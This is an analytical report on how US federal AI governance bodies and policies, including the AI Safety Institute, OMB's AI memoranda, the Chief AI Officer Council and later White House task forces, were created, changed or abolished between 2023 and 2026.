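The bureau used its legal power through the January survey, but the arrangement Buchanan described was never finished. Because companies' answers are confidential, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether anyone in government acted on them.

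### Voluntary tests

The institute made more progress by seeking voluntary cooperation. In August 2024 it signed agreements on research and testing with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, as announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Buchanan told CSIS in December that both companies had chosen to give the institute systems before their public release, including an OpenAI system that came out only days before he spoke.

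He thought the companies were interested because the government had expertise they lacked. Employees had told him that their companies knew little about how AI might contribute to biological threats, while the Energy and Defense Departments had worked on such threats for decades. Gregory Allen, who interviewed him, suggested that the companies also had a commercial reason, since customers might come to expect the tests even though no law required them.

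Early access was an achievement for an office less than a year old with about $10 million. But only two of the sixteen companies that had made the White House's voluntary safety commitments had signed testing agreements. Buchanan said the other main companies were interested, but he had no power to make them sign, and the institute could not stop a release if a test went badly. He did not describe what the testers had found or whether a company had changed anything as a result, which would be better evidence of the institute's value than the agreements.

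### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

OSTP had a more direct route to results in its work on made-to-order DNA. Biden's worry was that AI could make it easier to design something dangerous, which a customer might then order from a commercial supplier. The order divided the work in four:

1. OSTP wrote a framework for identifying dangerous sequences, checking customers and reporting suspicious orders. It published this in late April 2024, around the order's 180-day deadline.
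2. NIST worked with industry on the technical details, such as specifications for screening and secure ways to manage databases of dangerous sequences.
3. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant recipients to use suppliers that followed it.
4. The Department of Homeland Security was to develop ways of testing whether the screening worked, and report on the results every year.

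Under the terms of its federal grant, a university laboratory can buy DNA only from a supplier that compares the ordered sequence with a database of dangerous ones, checks that the laboratory is a legitimate customer, and reports suspicious orders. The law does not require suppliers to do any of this.

This design gave suppliers a financial reason to follow voluntary guidance, an incentive missing from the institute's guidance for AI developers. But a supplier could still sell unscreened DNA to buyers without federal funding. The design also depended on agencies writing similar conditions into their grants, and Biden made the national security adviser and the OSTP director responsible for keeping those conditions consistent. Both sat on the White House AI Council, but the order did not assign the task to the council.

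### The national security memorandum

The National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden signed in October 2024, covered the national security systems that OMB's rules left out. Jake Sullivan's National Security Council staff led the work.

Buchanan told CSIS that the memorandum dealt with an unusual problem because private companies were paying for the development of advanced AI. The military had paid for much of the early development of nuclear technology, space flight and the internet, so the government understood those technologies and could shape them. Defense officials had years of experience with narrower AI systems that did one task, but now had to learn to use general-purpose models built by private companies.

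Unlike the order, the memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute presidential recognition. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing and directed it to "issue guidance for AI developers on how to test, evaluate, and manage risks". *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of the institute's guidance, contains this wording and adds appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

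In November 2024, only two months before the end of Biden's term, the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (for "Testing Risks of AI for National Security") with other agencies. The institute chaired it, and the members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. It was needed because the order had given closely related work to several departments. Energy, for example, was building its own tools to test whether models could help with nuclear or biological threats, while Homeland Security was assessing the same kinds of danger for a report to the President. The taskforce brought together the people who did the testing, which the council, with its cabinet secretaries and their designees, was poorly suited to do.

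A speaker at the CSIS event thought the memorandum seemed to come from a different administration than the order and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Buchanan replied that the same people had written the documents, and that safety rules help a technology advance, as they had with railroads. The speaker still had a point about emphasis, since the Blueprint was about protecting people from automated decisions, while much of the memorandum was about getting the government to adopt advanced AI faster.

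The memorandum also directed Buchanan's office to study what was holding back the construction of data centers and their power supply. That work had already begun in September, when Zients, Sullivan and Brainard met the heads of AI companies, data center builders and utilities. Buchanan said permits had moved faster since then. Senior White House staff did the convening themselves on this issue, which involved the Energy Department, environmental rules and state governments.

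### The National AI Advisory Committee

Biden's order sought advice from several outside groups. It gave the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology 180 days to report on AI in scientific research. It also required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, and Homeland Security to set up an advisory board on AI and critical infrastructure. The order does not mention the National AI Advisory Committee, although Congress had created it to advise on AI.

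The Secretary of Commerce appoints the committee's members from companies, universities and civil society to advise the President and the National AI Initiative Office. The committee had no seat on the White House AI Council, and Reed could not easily have given it one, because section 12 let him add only the heads of agencies and executive offices. It could best reach the council through Raimondo, who appointed its members, and Prabhakar, whose office included the National AI Initiative Office.

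In its first annual report in May 2023, the committee called for senior AI leadership in every agency, for the White House to fill vacant AI posts, and for wider use of NIST's risk framework. In 2024, its members working on law enforcement argued for narrowing the exemptions that let agencies leave police tools out of their public AI inventories.

Some of the 2023 advice resembles M-24-10, in which OMB required every agency to name a Chief AI Officer and based the minimum safeguards partly on NIST's framework. But Biden's order had told OMB to do both, so any influence the committee had probably came earlier, while Reed's group was preparing the order. The ideas could also have come from elsewhere. An order President Trump signed in December 2020 had already given agency officials responsibilities for AI, and NIST's framework had many supporters inside Commerce. The 2024 advice on police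 tools came too late to shape much of M-24-10, which OMB had published in draft in November 2023.

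## What was abolished and what survived after January 2025

Hours after taking office on 20 January 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. This ended the White House AI Council's only legal basis, Section 12 of Executive Order 14110, after less than fifteen months, so Trump didn't need a separate decision to close the Council.

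The rescission left in place what agencies had already issued. M-24-10 stayed in force because it was OMB's own memorandum and rested partly on statutes. Three days after the rescission, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review agency actions under Biden's order and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. It also called for an AI action plan, which the White House published that July.

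### Did the order burden companies?

The Trump administration argued that Biden's order burdened AI companies and held back American innovation. The White House's June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". According to MeriTalk, the action plan praises OMB for "reducing onerous rules".

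Buchanan had already answered this charge in December 2024, because Trump's campaign had promised to revoke the order. He told CSIS that the Biden administration had taken a "light touch" and had not regulated AI. He listed its priorities as building infrastructure, making systems safe, attracting talent, using AI for national security and staying ahead of China, and said that most of this was "not particularly partisan". He expected Trump's team to disagree mainly about AI in domestic agencies and predicted more continuity than change.

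Buchanan's argument about what companies had to do was stronger than the administration's. The order's main requirement for AI developers was to report on their largest models, and the rule that would have made those reports regular was still a proposal. M-24-10 bound agencies, though it would also have affected companies selling AI to them. The administration's case is stronger as a concern about the future, since a government that collects quarterly reports on a technology may later decide to regulate it.

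### OMB's replacement for M-24-10

OMB issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, about ten days after the deadline. The safeguards in M-24-10 had been mandatory for only four months by then.

The new memorandum kept more of the old one than the talk of onerous rules suggests:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officers | Every agency names one within 60 days | Every agency keeps or names one within 60 days |
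| Risk classes | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | A single class, "high-impact" |
| Minimum practices | Testing, risk assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight and public notice; for rights-impacting AI, also checks for discrimination, appeals and opting out | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
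| Waivers | The agency's Chief AI Officer decides, tells OMB and publishes a summary | The same |

The definition of high-impact AI still depends on whether the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. The largest cuts were to the extra duties for rights-impacting systems. M-25-21 has no separate section on finding and reducing discrimination and does not require agencies to let people opt out. At the airport checkpoint, Homeland Security would still have to test its cameras and let wrongly rejected travelers appeal, but OMB would no longer require it to offer a manual check to travelers who prefer one.

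M-25-21 also lets agencies run small, temporary pilots without the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. That seems a reasonable way to test a system, provided the pilots end. The memo also requires agencies to write policies on generative AI and to publish AI strategies by the end of September 2025, according to GAO, which published a list of 94 current federal AI requirements that month.

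OMB left the weak waiver process unchanged. It could not have dropped the guidance altogether, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to update it every two years until 2037, with the next update due by 3 April 2027. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 also requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. But Congress left the content of the guidance largely to OMB, so the law did not guarantee the safeguards in it.

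The change of administration didn't speed up agencies' work on GAO's December 2023 recommendations. By GAO's count, agencies had carried out no more of them by July 2025 than by August 2024.

### The Chief AI Officer Council

The Chief AI Officer Council also began under Biden's order, but an OMB memo, M-25-21, gave it a new basis. The memo committed OMB to convene and chair such a council before 2 July 2025, for up to five years. On 23 July, the action plan named it the "primary venue for interagency coordination and collaboration on AI adoption".

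It was hard to tell whether the council still existed. MeriTalk searched that week and found no information on its current membership or functions, and no announcement that it had met again. OMB did not reply to MeriTalk's questions. It may have convened the council by the deadline without telling the public.

By June 2026, Denford, Dawson and Desouza had compared 17 members from the Biden years with nine current ones in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026). They describe the Biden approach as governance-led adoption, in which agencies could use AI once they had the right reviews in place. Under Trump, they argue, governance serves adoption, and an official's success depends on getting systems into use. More than a year after M-25-21, they still described Trump's version as being in "the early stages of organization".

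The two memoranda clearly differ in their aims, but the evidence about personnel is much weaker. Denford and colleagues report that 89% of the Trump-era members came from government jobs, against 19% of the Biden-era members, and infer that the Biden-era group specialized in ideas and the Trump-era group in carrying them out. However, they classified Biden's members by the job they held before joining and Trump's by their current job. Nearly everyone on a council of federal officials currently works for the government, so this difference in method alone could produce most of the gap. Both lists also have fewer than 24 members, although 24 large agencies belonged to the council under Biden, which suggests that the researchers' directory was incomplete.

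It is safest to conclude only that the Chief AI Officer Council exists and has members. There is no public information on how often it meets or whether it has changed what any agency does.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISSI

Because the Commerce Department had created the AI Safety Institute by its own decision, Trump's rescission did not close it. Howard Lutnick, the new Secretary of Commerce, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He presented the change as a turn away from regulation, although the institute had never regulated anyone. The center was to remain the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. It was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems.

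On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The institute's name has changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The center has a modest formal place in the government's plans for advanced models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gives three officials the lead on deploying advanced models securely: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the National Security Agency; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency. They had 60 days to develop the arrangements and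 had to consult other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST.

Participation is voluntary for companies, as it was under the Biden-era testing agreements. The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's policy summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

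In practice, Commerce does more than the order's wording suggests. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the department manages the voluntary reviews and that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have gone through them. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) says CAISI has a role in this testing. The institute's reach has grown, since it had agreements with only two of those companies at the end of 2024.

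The center itself looks fragile. It still receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Outsiders know which companies submit models, but without the evaluations they have little way to judge the tests.

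Control of CAISI has been moving toward the White House. In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, said that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, while a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. The two accounts are compatible, though each favors the speaker's own side. Two former officials separately told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

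The new arrangement is more direct than the old route through NIST and the Secretary of Commerce, and might bring the center more attention and money. Critics fear that political staff could soften or withhold an unwelcome test result. That risk is more serious when the center no longer publishes its work, because outsiders would not see the original finding.

### Did a statute protect the other bodies?

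GAO's September 2025 report lists ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. Sorting them by their origins gives a rough test of whether a law from Congress protects a body better than a president's order:

| Origin | Groups on the list |
|---|---|
| Statute | OSTP; National AI Initiative Office; National AI Advisory Committee; the General Services Administration's AI Center of Excellence, which advises agencies on buying and using AI |
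| Executive order | National Science and Technology Council; President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology |
| Decision by the White House or a committee | Select Committee on AI; Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI; Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise; AI R&D Interagency Working Group |

The 2025 list includes all the statutory bodies, but also six that are not statutory. Because it covers only existing groups, the seven groups GAO named in 2024 are a fairer test of what survived. Six of them are on the 2025 list, and only the White House AI Council is missing. The total rose from seven to ten, but the four additions all predate the council, so the increase does not reflect newly created groups.

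A statute was therefore enough to keep a body on the list, but it wasn't necessary. The National Science and Technology Council has survived because each president has found it useful. The White House created the Select Committee, but the committee also does work required by the 2020 law on AI research. The survival of the President's Council of Advisors is less impressive, because Trump re-established it in January 2025 and could choose new members. The White House AI Council had no law behind it and no purpose separate from Biden's AI policy, and its chair was one of Biden's closest aides.

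Being on the list is also weak evidence that a body is active. OSTP and OMB declined to meet GAO's auditors, although OSTP sent written comments, and much of the list summarizes laws and charters. It still describes the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI as helping to increase the diversity of the workforce, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's orders against diversity programs.

This caution matters most for the National AI Advisory Committee. The 2020 law still requires it to exist, but GAO's entry does not show that it has a full membership or that anyone in the White House has asked for its advice. In October 2026, Trump's advisers commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors rather than from the committee.

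OSTP is in a stronger position. GAO found nine current government-wide AI requirements that apply to OSTP, including supporting the National AI Initiative Office. Kratsios also helps manage CAISSI, which gives him a direct role in model testing that Prabhakar did not have under Biden's order.

### Who coordinates now

No single body took over from the White House AI Council in January 2025. Executive Order 14179 assigned the AI action plan to Trump's science adviser, his national security adviser and a new Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, David Sacks. Unlike Buchanan, Sacks had a public role of his own, and he co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

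During 2026 the work returned to the chief of staff's office. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, coordinated the departments working on AI for about eight months, and calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler". Her job was close to Reed's, but she had no committee named in an order.

On 4 October Trump announced a more formal arrangement, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), it coordinates federal work on AI and the government's dealings with companies and the public, and reports to Trump and the chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and has also become Trump's "AI czar", an informal title. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael,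 the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

The force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned the report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The leaders have divided the other work, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and Cairncross handle a voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed in September. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government about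 breaches and other incidents. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

Like the White House AI Council, the force has no evident power to command departments, but it has a deadline, individual assignments and a much smaller leadership. Its leaders also run their own agencies, whereas Biden chose a council chair who did not run one. The four leaders do not include the Secretary of Commerce, whose department manages the model reviews. Leaving him out could repeat the coordination problem that White House officials complained about at CAISI.

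Kupor, a participant, told Axios that people in Washington naturally disagree, but that there is "no daylight" between Trump and his officials on the need to win the AI race. He suggested that the force might recommend dividing regulation among existing agencies. Curi's reporting shows more conflict than Kupor admitted. Wiles and Bessent had encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, while Sacks and Michael worried that regulation would slow development and reduce competition.

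On 6 November Trump announced that he was moving Wiles to another role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). Within five weeks of its creation, the force had lost one of the two people it reported to. The Information then described the White House as trying to fill a "void" in AI and cyber policy.

### When the council's records open

The National Archives holds the records of Biden's White House, including those of the chief of staff's office. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the public can request them from 20 January 2030, five years after Biden left office. Biden could restrict some categories for up to twelve years, until January 2037, including confidential advice among the President and his advisers. That category could cover much of what Reed's committee discussed.

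Some copies may be available sooner because OMB, OSTP and the Commerce Department are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can already ask them for agendas, invitations or notes that their officials kept from the council's meetings. The agencies can withhold internal deliberations but would find it harder to withhold attendance lists or meeting dates.
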